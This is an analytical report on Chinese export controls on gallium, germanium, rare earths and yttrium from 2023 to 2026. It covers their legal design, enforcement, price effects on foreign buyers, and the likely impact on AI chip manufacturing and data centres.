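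The announcement also said that MOFCOM would in principle refuse applications for foreign military users, companies on its control and watch lists, and those companies' branches and subsidiaries owned 50% or more. The same applied to uses linked to weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or "improving potential military capabilities", a phrase that could cover a good deal of heavy industry. Only exports for humanitarian emergencies were exempt from licensing, and the exporter had to notify MOFCOM of them within ten working days.

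Under one clause, MOFCOM would decide case by case on applications for material used to develop or produce logic chips at 14 nanometres or smaller, or memory chips with 256 or more layers. The same applied to the equipment and materials for making or testing such chips, and to research on AI with potential military uses. Makers of AI accelerators use processes far smaller than 14 nanometres, so a Taiwanese chip factory that needed a controlled target or a motor with a dysprosium magnet would have gone through this review, for which MOFCOM published no criteria.

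The memory part of the clause refers to 256 layers, a count that describes flash storage. The high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators is a stack of a dozen or so chips and would probably fall outside the wording. Finished AI processors aren't on the list of controlled products either, so the rule would have affected accelerators mainly through the factories that make them.

To track the rare earths, MOFCOM wanted every seller to give the next buyer a declaration of compliance stating what percentage of the item's value came from controlled Chinese material. A magnet maker would give one to a motor maker, who would calculate a new percentage and write another declaration for the robot maker. It wasn't clear how far down the supply chain this would reach. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More*, it was unclear whether "export" included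 a sale between two companies in the same foreign country.

MOFCOM defended the package as limited. It argued that rare earths have military uses and that controls on them are common international practice, according to a translated question-and-answer session in *The scope of rare earth items subject to this round of controls*, published by SMM, a Chinese metals information service.

### The American rules it resembles

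Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes Announcement 61 as a Chinese version of two American rules. Under the de minimis rule, the United States claims authority over a foreign-made product if controlled American parts or materials exceed a certain share of its value. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology, even if they contain nothing American. The United States has used the second rule since 2020 to stop Taiwanese factories from making chips for Huawei. China's restriction on half-owned subsidiaries also resembles the American rule of 29 September.

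China's 2024 regulation had already provided for re-export controls of both kinds, according to CISTEC's *China Promulgates Its Dual-Use Export Control Regulation* (2024), but China first tried to use them in October with Announcement 61. The earlier Announcement 46 also applied to foreigners, but in a simpler way, by forbidding them from transferring Chinese goods to certain Americans. It did not require foreign companies to apply for licences or claim authority over goods made outside China.

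China's threshold is 250 times lower than the usual American one, which is 25 per cent of a product's value, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries. The American calculation counts only content that would need a licence for the destination, while China's rule applied to sales to every country except China. But China's rule covered only a short list of products, while the American rules can reach almost any kind of good.

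The more important difference is probably how hard each rule is to ignore. A chip factory can't easily run without American software and equipment, so it has good reason to follow US rules even when no American official is checking. A motor maker that ignored China's rules would risk losing its supply of heavy rare-earth magnets. That threat is serious while the company has nowhere else to buy them, but it weakens once other refineries open.

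The full Chinese rule has never been in force. The provision on re-exporting Chinese-made items took effect on 9 October 2025 and lasted 29 days. The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, but on 7 November MOFCOM's Announcement 70 (2025) suspended all six October announcements until 10 November 2026. The suspension followed a trade truce between the United States and China, agreed at Busan, South Korea. On 9 November, MOFCOM's Announcement 72 (2025) suspended clause 2 of Announcement 46 until 27 November 2026.

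The October controls applied to all countries, so their suspension did too. European and Japanese companies got the same relief as American ones without negotiating for it, and they would lose it if the US and Chinese governments fell out. China never stopped requiring export licenses for the seven rare earths.

### Measures against Japanese buyers

Japan got no such truce, and on 6 January 2026 MOFCOM banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users, for military uses, and for any other end user or use that helps to raise Japan's military strength. MOFCOM said it was responding to remarks by Japan's leader that, in its view, hinted at armed intervention in the Taiwan Strait. *China Bans Exports of Dual-Use Items to Japanese Military* (2026), by the German law firm GvW Graf von Westphalen, explains that the ban, like Announcement 46, makes people in other countries liable if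 they pass on Chinese-made items in breach of it, but that the third category, on contributions to military strength, is new.

On paper, China's ban on dual-use exports to Japan is milder than what the United States faced, because a civilian buyer in Japan can still apply for gallium. Whether that helps depends on how cautious Chinese exporters are. A Japanese magnet maker may sell to both carmakers and defence contractors, and its Chinese supplier can't be sure where a given batch will go. Within two weeks of the ban, *On China's Ban on Exports of Dual-Use Items to Japan* (Nomura, Tojo and colleagues, 2026) cited press reports that companies had told Japanese importers they might halt shipments, although the ban covered only military users and uses.

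MOFCOM then began naming companies. Jiang and Xiong, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describe the first round in *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities* (2026). On 24 February MOFCOM put 20 Japanese organisations on its control list, which bars them from receiving Chinese dual-use items. It put another 20, including Subaru and Mitsubishi Materials, on its watch list because it could not verify their end users and end uses. Under the 2024 regulation, exporters can't use a general licence to supply a watch-listed buyer, and must attach a risk assessment and a written pledge of compliance to each application. On 29 June MOFCOM (2026) added 20 more Japanese organisations to the control list, including the National Institute for Defense Studies.

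Despite the truce, MOFCOM added ten American organisations to its control list in June 2026, after the Pentagon updated its own list of Chinese companies. The ten include the rare-earth miners MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which the United States is relying on to replace Chinese supply. In July MOFCOM added 14 EU organisations, including semiconductor companies and universities, in response to EU sanctions on 14 Chinese and Hong Kong entities, the law firm CMS reports in *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*. Sellers in other countries must also stop supplying listed organisations with Chinese dual-use items, though exporters can ask for an exception in special circumstances.

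### Where each measure stands

In November 2026 MOFCOM extended both suspensions by two months. The October package is now suspended until 10 January 2027, when the truce also expires, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The ban on mineral sales to the United States is suspended until 27 January, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research institute, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that general licensing requirements and the military ban remain.

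| Measure | Took effect | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of gallium and germanium, all destinations | 1 August 2023 | In force, November 2026 |
| Ban on all dual-use items for US military users and uses | 3 December 2024 | In force, November 2026 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US, with stricter graphite checks | 3 December 2024 | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
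| Licensing of tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium items | Early 2025 | In force, November 2025 |
| Licensing of seven rare earths, all destinations | 4 April 2025 | In force, November 2026 |
| October 2025 package: five more rare earths, equipment, know-how, batteries, graphite, superhard materials | Various dates | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| Licences for foreign-made goods with Chinese rare earths or technology | Never; planned for 1 December 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
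| Ban on dual-use items for Japan's military and anything that strengthens it | 6 January 2026 | In force, with new listings in June 2026 |
| Control-list bans on 40 Japanese, 10 American and 14 EU organisations | February to July 2026 | In force at the last listing, July 2026 |

If the suspensions lapse, the controls return without new legislation. Global Trade Alert, a project that monitors trade policy, already lists 11 January 2027 as the start date for Announcement 61 in its database entry on China.

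### Enforcement

Licensing works only if exporters declare their goods accurately. In June 2026 a large Chinese optics company disclosed that the anti-smuggling bureau of Shanghai customs had placed the company's chairman under "compulsory measures", a legal term for restrictions ranging from bail to detention. According to Morgan Lewis, the company allegedly declared lenses containing germanium as ordinary optical glass, and so avoided needing licences. Customs officers reportedly reviewed about three years of its export records. The case was under investigation, with no trial reported, but it probably affected other exporters well before any verdict.

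Foreigners can be detained too. The Japanese government confirmed in the same month that Chinese authorities had detained two Japanese employees of a major Japanese company in Dalian in May on suspicion of smuggling restricted goods. The case reportedly involved rare earths. Morgan Lewis calls it one of the first known cases of its kind.

Since 1 July 2026, a scheme under MOFCOM's Announcement 26 has also encouraged people to report violations involving strategic minerals. Examples include taking a controlled product apart and shipping it as components, routing it through a third country, and passing on controlled technology through joint research or a job offer. Colleagues and competitors are often better placed than customs officers to notice these violations. Freight forwarders and banks that knowingly help are also liable. A company that reports itself may get a lighter penalty, and MOFCOM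 may punish malicious false reports.

China has fewer ways to enforce its controls abroad. CMS mentions fines and confiscation of gains for foreign companies that supply listed organisations, but China would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in China. It can easily add the company to the control list, though, which hurts any firm that still needs Chinese material.

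Announcement 26 also creates a problem for companies that answer to two governments. A company commits a reportable violation if, without Chinese authorisation, it accepts a foreign government's request for an on-site check related to China's strategic-mineral controls. The United States uses end-use checks to enforce its own export controls, and some American defence contractors audit their suppliers for similar reasons. Morgan Lewis recommends that companies take legal advice before accepting or refusing such a request.

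## What happened to buyers when the controls took effect?

Foreign buyers soon paid much more for the controlled minerals, and some could not get enough at any price. Fewer buyers halted production. Some car plants and coating firms did so for a time, but the chipmakers that commented said they had not.

After a price rise, the buyer still gets the material but pays more. In a shortage, the buyer gets less than it needs and has to ration, draw on stock or turn customers away. In a stoppage, the stock has run out and a production line halts.

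### Gallium and germanium after August 2023

Chinese refiners stopped shipping gallium while they applied for the new licences. Within a month of the July 2023 announcement, the price of low-purity gallium in Rotterdam, the main European trading point, had risen over 43 per cent, according to CSIS. According to the US International Trade Commission, gallium prices rose 18 per cent in China between July and October 2023, to 1,975 yuan (about $270) a kilogram, and 68 per cent worldwide. Germanium rose 21 per cent over 2023, to about $2,840 a kilogram in mid-December.

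Part of that jump came from buyers who stocked up before the rules began. But prices did not fall back after the rush, and by early 2024 gallium cost nearly twice as much outside China as inside. Without controls, traders would buy in China and sell in Rotterdam until the gap closed. A gap that lasts for years is therefore decent evidence that the licences restrict supply.

How far exports fell is less clear. *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls*, from the price-reporting agency Fastmarkets, cites traders who said that Chinese gallium shipments returned to nearly their historic level after the first freeze, until a steep fall in October 2024. CSIS reads the customs data as a significant drop in the monthly average from August 2023 onwards. S&P Global (2025) reported a fall from 402.4 tonnes in December 2024 to 33.3 tonnes in February 2025, but the December figure can't be gallium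 metal alone, because China's net gallium exports for all of 2022 were about 159 tonnes. The trade category probably includes other products, so the 92 per cent drop is at best a rough indication.

China's December 2024 ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States seemed to change little at first. Chinese customs had recorded no direct exports of either metal to the United States since licensing began, and one European trader told Fastmarkets that China had "just officialized something that they were already doing". Three days after the announcement, gallium in Rotterdam still cost $470–550 a kilogram, the same as a month before.

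Some Chinese metal had been reaching the United States anyway. American trade data up to October 2024 recorded 1.1 tonnes of gallium and 4.5 tonnes of germanium of Chinese origin since the start of licensing. Some of it may have come from stocks that European traders bought before the controls. A larger flow probably doesn't appear in those numbers, because Chinese gallium counts as Japanese once a Japanese refiner has purified it. Traders understood the "end user" on a Chinese export license application to be whoever processed the metal enough to change its customs code, so the Japanese refiner could name itself and then sell to an American customer.

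The argument that the ban did matter depends on this indirect trade, since a refiner caught passing Chinese metal on to Americans could lose its only source of raw gallium over a small order. Holders of gallium in Europe stopped offering it for sale within days of the announcement. By mid-December the price was at its highest since 2011, and by May 2025 it had reached $687 a kilogram, over 150 per cent above its level before the controls. Prices inside China fell over the same period, because Chinese producers had too much gallium and solar manufacturers were moving to designs that don't use it. Korean sources told CSIS that firms in Korea had waited months for licences and that MOFCOM had refused some. Manufacturers in an American survey on 1 April 2025 reported "acute" shortages, particularly of germanium.

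Yet American imports of gallium metal rose during the ban. *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, an assessment by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, found that they more than tripled by weight in 2025 and rose in value from $4 million to $15 million. Canada, Japan and Germany had become the main suppliers. Takshashila concludes that China raised American costs without reducing American consumption, which held steady in the official statistics. So the threat against third-country sellers did not stop imports through those countries, though it may well have made them more expensive.

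The consumption figure is a weaker support than Takshashila takes it to be. American imports of gallium arsenide wafers, by weight, fell as follows:

| Year | Gallium arsenide wafers imported by the US |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 424 tonnes |
| 2023 | 163 tonnes |
| 2024 | 152 tonnes |
| 2025 | 110 tonnes |

Gallium makes up about 48 per cent of gallium arsenide by weight, so even the 110 tonnes of wafers imported in 2025 would contain some 53 tonnes of gallium, nearly three times the 19 tonnes that American firms reported using. Unless the customs weights include a lot of other material, the reported figure must leave out most of the gallium in imported wafers. It could therefore stay level even if firms that buy wafers ran short. It is also unclear whether China's controls caused the fall in wafer imports. Most of the fall happened in 2023, when licensing applied for only five months, and China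 had directly supplied less than 5 per cent of these wafers. Weaker demand probably explains a good part of it.

The United States publishes no comparable consumption figure for germanium. Imports of germanium metal rose 57 per cent in 2023, to 22 tonnes, and were 21 tonnes in 2024. In 2025 they fell to about a third of that, while imports of germanium oxide recovered to 17 tonnes. Takshashila infers that buyers had stocked up on metal and then used that stock, with help from recycling and the government's reserve. That is plausible, but the same figures would also fit a modest shortage. By January 2026, wholesale prices for high-purity germanium had reached 2.2 times their level three years earlier.

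China's ban on gallium exports to the United States has been on hold since November 2025, but gallium has stayed expensive for foreign buyers. A year later they were paying about 12 times the Chinese price, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Wang (2026) in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, a Chinese-language article for the news site Guancha. Export licensing, which covers every destination, seems to have raised the price more than the ban did.

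### The modelled cost of a full cut-off

The U.S. Geological Survey's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024), published weeks before the ban, estimates the cost of a complete cut-off. It assumes that China sells no gallium or germanium to anyone abroad for one year, which is much harsher than a ban on sales to the United States alone.

| Cut-off | China's net exports, 2022 | Fall in supply outside China | Price outside China | Loss of US GDP | Range |
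|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 159 t | 39.5% | over 2.5 times as high | $3.1 billion | $1.7–8.2 billion |
| Germanium | 35 t | 5.5% | 26% higher | $0.4 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Both | | | | $3.4 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

The gallium loss is about 0.013 per cent of American GDP. CSIS estimated the cost of a gallium embargo at $8 billion, but that is the top of the range.

The model first subtracts what foreign stockholders could release from the Chinese exports that disappear, then calculates the price at which producers elsewhere supply as much as buyers still want. The result depends on elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. The estimate for gallium demand is −0.53, meaning that a 1 per cent price rise cuts purchases by about 0.53 per cent. If the quantity falls to 60.5 per cent of its old level, the price has to rise to 0.605^(−1/0.53),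 or about 2.6 times the old one. Germanium is barely affected because producers and stockholders outside China could cover most of the gap. Stocks alone would offset the loss of up to 58 per cent of Chinese exports.

The model then cuts American gallium supply by the same percentage as everyone else's. Using a table of what each of 405 American industries buys from the others, it finds the pattern of output closest to the old one that uses no more gallium than remains. The shortage directly reduces only the part of an industry's output that contains gallium, though the industry's customers can lose output too. Chipmaking accounts for 46.5 per cent of the loss, and the rest is spread over many industries, including circuit boards, car electronics and computers.

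Higher prices account for only 6.1 per cent of the gallium loss. The other 94 per cent comes from goods that manufacturers don't make because they can't get the metal. One would expect this split, since gallium makes up so little of a device's cost.

Some of the model's assumptions lower its estimate of the loss. It treats all forms of gallium as interchangeable, although a firm that needs a high-purity crystal can't use raw metal. It also leaves out finished devices that foreign factories could no longer make and sell to Americans. Another assumption raises the estimate, because the model doesn't let downstream customers reduce the loss by switching, for example from wireless links to fibre.

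The USGS price forecast looks too low. By May 2025, gallium in Rotterdam had reached two and a half times its pre-control price, roughly what the USGS model predicts for a worldwide cut-off, even though China was still licensing some exports. Stockpiling probably explains part of the increase. USGS also warns that its method may overstate how readily gallium buyers cut back in the short run, and buyers who can't cut back bid the price up further.

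### Magnets after April 2025

The rare-earth controls of April 2025 hurt a different group of buyers. Carmakers use magnets containing dysprosium or terbium in many small motors, and they generally hold little stock because they time deliveries to the production schedule.

Car plants began to stop production within weeks. According to press reports at the time, Ford closed the Chicago plant that builds its Explorer for about a week in May 2025, and Suzuki halted most production of its Swift in Japan from late May until about the middle of June. Suzuki cited only a shortage of parts. China then let many rare-earth exports resume, which is one reason these halts lasted only days or weeks.

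Supply remained uneven, though. Wang recounts a May 2026 Reuters report about a large American company with military and civilian business that was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it couldn't get Chinese licences. The White House took up its case with Beijing. In September 2026, American and Japanese officials and companies met to discuss yttrium and magnets, and Japan hoped that large American firms would press Washington to negotiate on supply. In October, China and the European Union reached an understanding on a "green channel" for rare earths and magnets.

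Prices for dysprosium and terbium, the two heavy rare earths used in magnets, kept climbing outside China. Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026) cites the price agency Benchmark, which put dysprosium oxide delivered to Europe at 6.8 times the Chinese price at the end of June 2026 and about 16.3 times at the end of September. In September, dysprosium oxide averaged $3,500 a kilogram in Europe and terbium oxide averaged $6,745. Fastmarkets put the dysprosium gap at only about five times in late August, but that was before the September surge, and it used a Chinese export price, while Benchmark uses a price delivered inside China. Chinese customs recorded no exports of dysprosium or terbium oxide to Japan in 2026. Japan has another source, a separation plant in Malaysia from which the trading company Sojitz has imported both elements since October 2025.

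Neodymium and praseodymium, the ordinary magnet materials, are a useful comparison because China doesn't license them. Their price outside China fell in the third quarter of 2026 because of oversupply, dropping below the minimum that the Pentagon had guaranteed. Buyers of the heavy additives were bidding against one another at the same time, which is hard to explain by a general boom in magnets.

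American law also accounts for some of the gap. From 1 January 2027 the Pentagon cannot buy magnets containing material mined, refined or melted in China, and traders told Fastmarkets that American buyers were paying more to secure other sources before the deadline. Customers who must have non-Chinese dysprosium will pay a premium even if Chinese licences are easy to get.

### Yttrium in 2025 and 2026

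Yttrium is the most extreme case. It is used in heat-resistant coatings for jet engines and gas turbines, and in protective coatings inside chip-etching machines. China has continuously required export licences for it since April 2025.

| Date | Yttrium oxide in Europe, per kg | In China, per kg | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about $6 | | |
| November 2025 | $270 | about $7 | about 39 |
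| November 2026 | about $1,150 | $9.14 | about 125 |

*The world is running out of yttrium* (Jacobs) gives the November 2025 prices and a rise of 4,400 per cent since January, which implies the $6 starting point. The 2026 prices are from Argus Media, as reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* (Kern, 2026). Very little yttrium is sold at such prices. Argus's head of metals pricing for Asia told Bloomberg that a seller will sometimes discover 100 tonnes in a warehouse and offer it at $1 million a tonne. The price therefore reflects how desperate the last few buyers are more than what most users have paid.

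China's exports of yttrium products to the United States fell from 333 tonnes in the eight months before the controls to 17 tonnes in the eight months after, Reuters reported from Chinese customs data in February 2026. The earlier rate was in line with American demand of about 470 tonnes a year, so after the controls the United States was receiving perhaps a twentieth of what it used. Shipments have since been irregular. Wang reports about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide in March 2026, none in May or June, and some again in July. Some Chinese suppliers with a licence still hesitate to ship because they fear the goods will end up with a restricted user.

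Japan's supply shrank even more. According to Wang, Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in January–September 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. Wang gives no source for these totals, but customs figures reported by AFP also show a fall, from 51 tonnes in September 2025 to 4 tonnes in September 2026.

Japanese buyers found some yttrium elsewhere, notably in South Korea and the United States, but total imports fell by about 70 per cent, to 294 tonnes. That implies roughly 980 tonnes the year before, of which about 90 came from outside China. So Japan roughly tripled its purchases from other countries but replaced only a fifth of the Chinese supply it had lost. These sources may not last. The chief executive of Aclara, a rare-earth mining company, thinks that most yttrium on the market outside China left China before the controls. In September 2026 Japan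 paid on average 64 times as much per kilogram as a year earlier.

China still exports yttrium, but in late 2026 its exports of the oxide to all countries were about two-fifths of their 2023–24 average. Exports to the United States and Japan fell much further, so exports to other countries must have fallen less.

The firms that ran short were mostly small ones in the middle of the supply chain. In February 2026, two North American coating companies told Reuters that they had paused production because they lacked yttrium, and one was turning away smaller and overseas customers to keep material for engine makers. Another firm ran out and stopped selling products with yttrium oxide. The news reports do not give the length of the pauses. By late 2025, one trader's inventory had dropped from 200 tonnes to 5.

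Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese materials company, planned to buy yttrium in China, process it in Japan into coating material for chip equipment, and sell the material to Chinese customers. It opened a sales office in Shenyang for this business in April 2026. By August, its president said the company had no yttrium to spare for exports to China, and the office might have to close. Chinese equipment makers may now buy the coating material from Chinese suppliers instead. Those suppliers can also export certain finished coating powders without a licence, so a shortage of raw yttrium oxide could move the processing business to China permanently if customers approve the Chinese powders.

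Chip production seems to have held up. Reuters found in February 2026 that shortages of yttrium and scandium had not yet reduced the output of chips or jet engines. In November 2026, about nineteen months after licensing began, the Japanese memory-chip maker Kioxia and the engine-parts maker IHI both said their production was unaffected for the time being. Companies have reasons to reassure investors, but a halted chip factory would be hard to hide from customers for long.

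Scandium may be the scarcer of the two for some chipmakers, who use it in components for 5G phones and base stations. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that stocks would probably last months rather than years. Many American chipmakers had bought scandium through third countries, so, like gallium buyers, they ran into trouble when China asked licence applicants to name the end user. Industry sources described delayed licences, but no one reported a stopped production line.

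### How a shortage becomes a stoppage

The size of a price rise is a poor guide to which factories stop. Yttrium in Europe became nearly 200 times as expensive without halting an engine line, while car plants stopped for lack of magnets within two months of the controls. The amount of stock between the shortage and the factory mattered more. Before a chip factory misses a delivery, a trader, a powder maker and a coating firm usually have to run down their own stocks, and large customers get served first. These stocks delay the effect on factories but also hide the problem, since the last firm in the chain can truthfully report normal production while its suppliers are rationing.

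Japan's yttrium imports show how large a shortfall such a buffer has to cover. They fell by nearly 690 tonnes over nine months, or about 76 tonnes a month. If Japanese firms had kept using yttrium at the earlier rate, and none of the earlier imports were going into storage, they would have drawn the whole shortfall from stock. They probably also used less, by rationing and by dropping less profitable work, which is a loss even though no one announces it as a stoppage.

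Outsiders don't know how long the remaining stocks will last. Estimates of the yttrium held outside China in late 2025 ranged from one to twelve months of consumption. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Japan was months from running out, but Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, denied it. Japan keeps the size of its rare-metal reserve secret, so outsiders can't check either claim.

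## Would a cut-off stop AI chips from being made or run?

Installed AI chips would keep running after a complete cut-off, and the supply of new ones would slow before any factory stopped. An accelerator contains hardly any of the minerals that China licenses. Chipmakers depend on those minerals more through their factory equipment, above all the yttrium coatings inside etching machines.

Every wafer a factory makes uses up some of the minerals that go into the chips, so a shortage of those minerals cuts output as soon as stocks run out. The coated parts of the factory's machines wear out over weeks or months. Fans, cables and motors last for years, and a data centre that already has them needs only spares.

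### Minerals in the chip

The processor in an accelerator is silicon with traces of other elements. Chipmakers grow small regions of silicon-germanium in its transistors. Germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms, so these regions squeeze the silicon beside them, which makes current flow through it faster. Tom's Hardware's *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten global chipmaking supply chains* estimates that a 300-millimetre wafer uses about a gram of germanium. A solid germanium film 100 nanometres thick over the whole surface would weigh less than 0.04 grams, so most of that gram can't end up on the wafer. Either the estimate is too high or most of the germanium gas passes through the machine unused.

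Accelerators depend on germanium, and chipmakers have no ready substitute because a new transistor design takes years to develop. But accelerators need so little germanium that producers outside China could probably supply it. Even at a gram per wafer, a million wafers would need only a tonne. CSIS's *Mineral Demands for Resilient Semiconductor Supply Chains* cites a USGS estimate of 140 tonnes of primary germanium production in 2021.

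Gallium matters less to the processor. CSIS's *From Mine to Microchip* lists it among the dopants, elements that chipmakers add to silicon in trace amounts to change how it conducts electricity. Boron does the same job and is the usual choice. Manufacturers also build whole chips from gallium compounds, but for radios, radar, lighting and power conversion. CSIS rates gallium as having the highest "disruption potential" of any semiconductor material, meaning that China dominates supply and buyers have few alternatives, but the rating mostly reflects those uses.

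Scandium is also largely a radio material. Phones and base stations for 5G need filters to separate frequency bands, and the best ones are made of aluminium nitride with scandium added. Aluminium nitride changes shape under a voltage, and replacing 35 per cent of the atoms with scandium makes this response 2.6 times as strong, according to *Yttrium and Scandium Shortage!* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes. Plain aluminium nitride still works, but less well. A wafer of these filters needs a few grams of scandium, but the world produces only several tens of tonnes a year.

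Dylan Patel's warning about American scandium stocks concerned these radio components, according to Taipei Times (2026). Accelerators communicate over wires and fibre, so they do not need such filters. Reuters' *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce, sources say* also mentions a role for scandium in advanced chip processing and packaging but does not describe it, so making accelerators may still depend on scandium to a small degree.

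Tungsten, used in electrical contacts, is probably the most important Chinese-controlled material in the chip itself. Akimitsu quotes the USGS as saying that its substitutes reduce the amount of tungsten used rather than replace it. But most tungsten goes into cutting tools and hard alloys, and chipmakers need little. They could outbid toolmakers for some of the roughly 18,000 tonnes produced outside China each year.

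### Yttrium in etching machines

To cut a circuit pattern into a wafer, a factory puts the wafer in a vacuum chamber and turns a gas into plasma, a mixture of charged particles that eats away the exposed material. The plasma also erodes the chamber walls, and small particles flake off and fall on the wafer, where each one can ruin a chip. Wang explains that equipment makers coat the chamber's exposed parts with yttrium oxide or another yttrium compound, which the plasma erodes much more slowly.

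Manufacturers don't publish how much yttrium this takes, but the coating's thickness and area give a rough estimate. A coating 0.15 millimetres thick over one square metre weighs about 0.75 kilograms. Coating firms spray it on as molten powder, and much of the powder misses or bounces off, so 2 kilograms of powder per chamber is a reasonable guess. Firms can also strip and recoat worn parts, which takes more yttrium.

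The substitutes for yttrium oxide are poor. Equipment makers previously used aluminium oxide, which wears away faster. Yttrium aluminium garnet resists plasma well and contains about half as much yttrium by volume, so switching to it would stretch supplies, but only after months of testing.

A factory that ran out of coated parts could go on etching for a while. According to cnyes, it would have to stop its machines for maintenance more often and replace parts sooner. It could also leave worn parts in longer and accept more defects, which would hurt makers of AI processors more than most. In the simplest model of chip yield, the share of good chips is e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. If D rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the yield of a phone chip of 1 square centimetre falls from 90 to 82 per cent, while that of an AI processor of 8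 square centimetres falls from 45 to 20 per cent. Designers reduce these losses by including spare circuits and switching off faulty ones, but large chips are still affected most.

Making accelerators therefore requires yttrium, even though the chips contain none. Making the memory beside them also requires it, because memory makers etch their wafers in similar machines.

### Other materials in the chip factory

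Germanium, which lets infrared light through, is also the main lens material in carbon dioxide lasers. These lasers cut wafers and circuit boards, drill tiny connecting holes, and power the light source in extreme-ultraviolet scanners. *China's mineral export controls make a chip supply-chain crisis real* (ETNews, 2026), a December article in a South Korean trade daily, reported that Korean makers of laser equipment couldn't get enough lenses from Japan. One industry source said that the Japanese parts maker had about a year's stock of germanium at the start of 2026 and had nearly run out. The wait for buyers had reportedly grown from a year at most to three to four years.

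This is the most direct sign so far that the controls are affecting chipmaking equipment, but the source is unnamed. ETNews also doesn't report a shortage at ASML, which makes the scanners, or at its laser suppliers. Manufacturers can make infrared lenses from zinc selenide instead, but would have to redesign and retest the equipment. A factory that already has its lasers would run short only when the lenses wore out.

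Polishing is a much smaller worry. Factories flatten the layers of a chip by pressing the wafer against a pad covered with slurry, a liquid full of fine abrasive particles. Some slurries contain cerium oxide, which is particularly good at removing silicon oxide without removing other materials. Silica slurries can do many of the same jobs. Cerium is also cheap, plentiful and outside MOFCOM's controls. A slurry maker could find a new source of particles, though it would need time to approve it.

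Motors with rare-earth magnets move wafers through the factory and position them under the scanner, where an error of a few nanometres spoils the pattern. Akimitsu notes that ferrite magnets, the usual alternative, have about a tenth of the strength of neodymium magnets. A scanner maker couldn't just switch to ferrite, because the motors would be heavier and slower. But ASML needs only a tiny share of the world's magnets, because it builds a few hundred scanners a year, while carmakers put magnets in tens of millions of cars. The magnets also last for years, so an embargo on them would delay new machines and some spare parts while existing machines kept working.

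### Minerals in the data centre

Electricity reaches a data centre at high voltage, but an accelerator needs less than one volt. Several converters step the voltage down by switching the current on and off very quickly. Gallium nitride transistors switch faster than silicon ones and waste less power, so the converters can be smaller and cooler. The transistors need little gallium. A gallium nitride layer 5 micrometres thick on a 200-millimetre silicon wafer contains less than a gram, though the process that grows the layer wastes some.

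Akimitsu lists no substitute for gallium, while CSIS points to silicon carbide. Both are right, because gallium nitride cannot be made without gallium, but power converters can use switches made of other materials. Data centres ran on silicon converters for decades and could do so again, with larger power supplies and higher electricity bills. Each extra percentage point of power lost in conversion would waste about 1 more megawatt at a 100-megawatt data centre.

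Optical links are harder to replace. Thousands of accelerators working on one AI model have to exchange data constantly, and beyond a few metres they mostly do it with light. Copper cable can replace optical links only over the shortest distances. Many short links use gallium arsenide lasers, while longer ones use indium phosphide, and China also requires export licences for indium. But each laser needs very little gallium. A gallium arsenide wafer 150 millimetres across contains about 30 grams of gallium and has room for more than 200,000 lasers a quarter of a millimetre wide. Recycled gallium and the few tonnes that Japan and Russia produce would be enough for a great many lasers if laser makers had priority.

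Optical fibre has germanium in its core to raise the refractive index, which keeps light from leaking out. CSIS puts fibre at a third of germanium demand, which would be about 47 of the 140 tonnes produced in 2021. Most of the world's fibre goes into telephone and internet networks, and data centres use a fraction of it. Manufacturers can avoid germanium by using a pure silica core and adding fluorine to the outer layer, but this fibre costs more. Installed fibre lasts for decades.

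Fans and disk drives contain magnets. In a disk drive, a magnet containing dysprosium helps move the arm that reads and writes data, according to Tom's Hardware. Flash storage has no magnets but costs more per unit of data. AI servers already use flash for the data they work on and disks mainly for bulk storage, so a shortage of drives would raise costs but wouldn't idle the accelerators. Fan makers can use ferrite magnets if they accept a bigger or weaker motor. Buyers can also use less dysprosium. Akimitsu cites a US Department of Energy estimate that a doubling of the price would cut the heavy rare-earth content of certain magnets by about 43 per cent.

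### Why a tiny cost matters

When an input makes up a tiny share of a chip's cost, refusing to sell it does far more harm than raising its price.

Yttrium shows the difference. This example assumes that an etching chamber's coating uses 2 kilograms of yttrium oxide and lasts for 5,000 wafers, and that an advanced wafer is etched 100 times, though real figures vary by machine and factory. *What helium reveals about the next chip shortage*, by the supply-chain software company Kinaxis, puts the wafer's value at about $15,000. This is a rough number, but the result hardly changes if it is off by a third.

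| | Ordinary price | After a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Yttrium oxide, per kg | $10 | $1,000 |
| Coating for one chamber | $20 | $2,000 |
| Cost per etching step | $0.004 | $0.40 |
| Cost per finished wafer | $0.40 | $40 |
| Share of the wafer's value | 0.003% | 0.27% |

If a wafer yields 30 working processors, each would cost about $1.30 more to make. Accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so the increase would be negligible.

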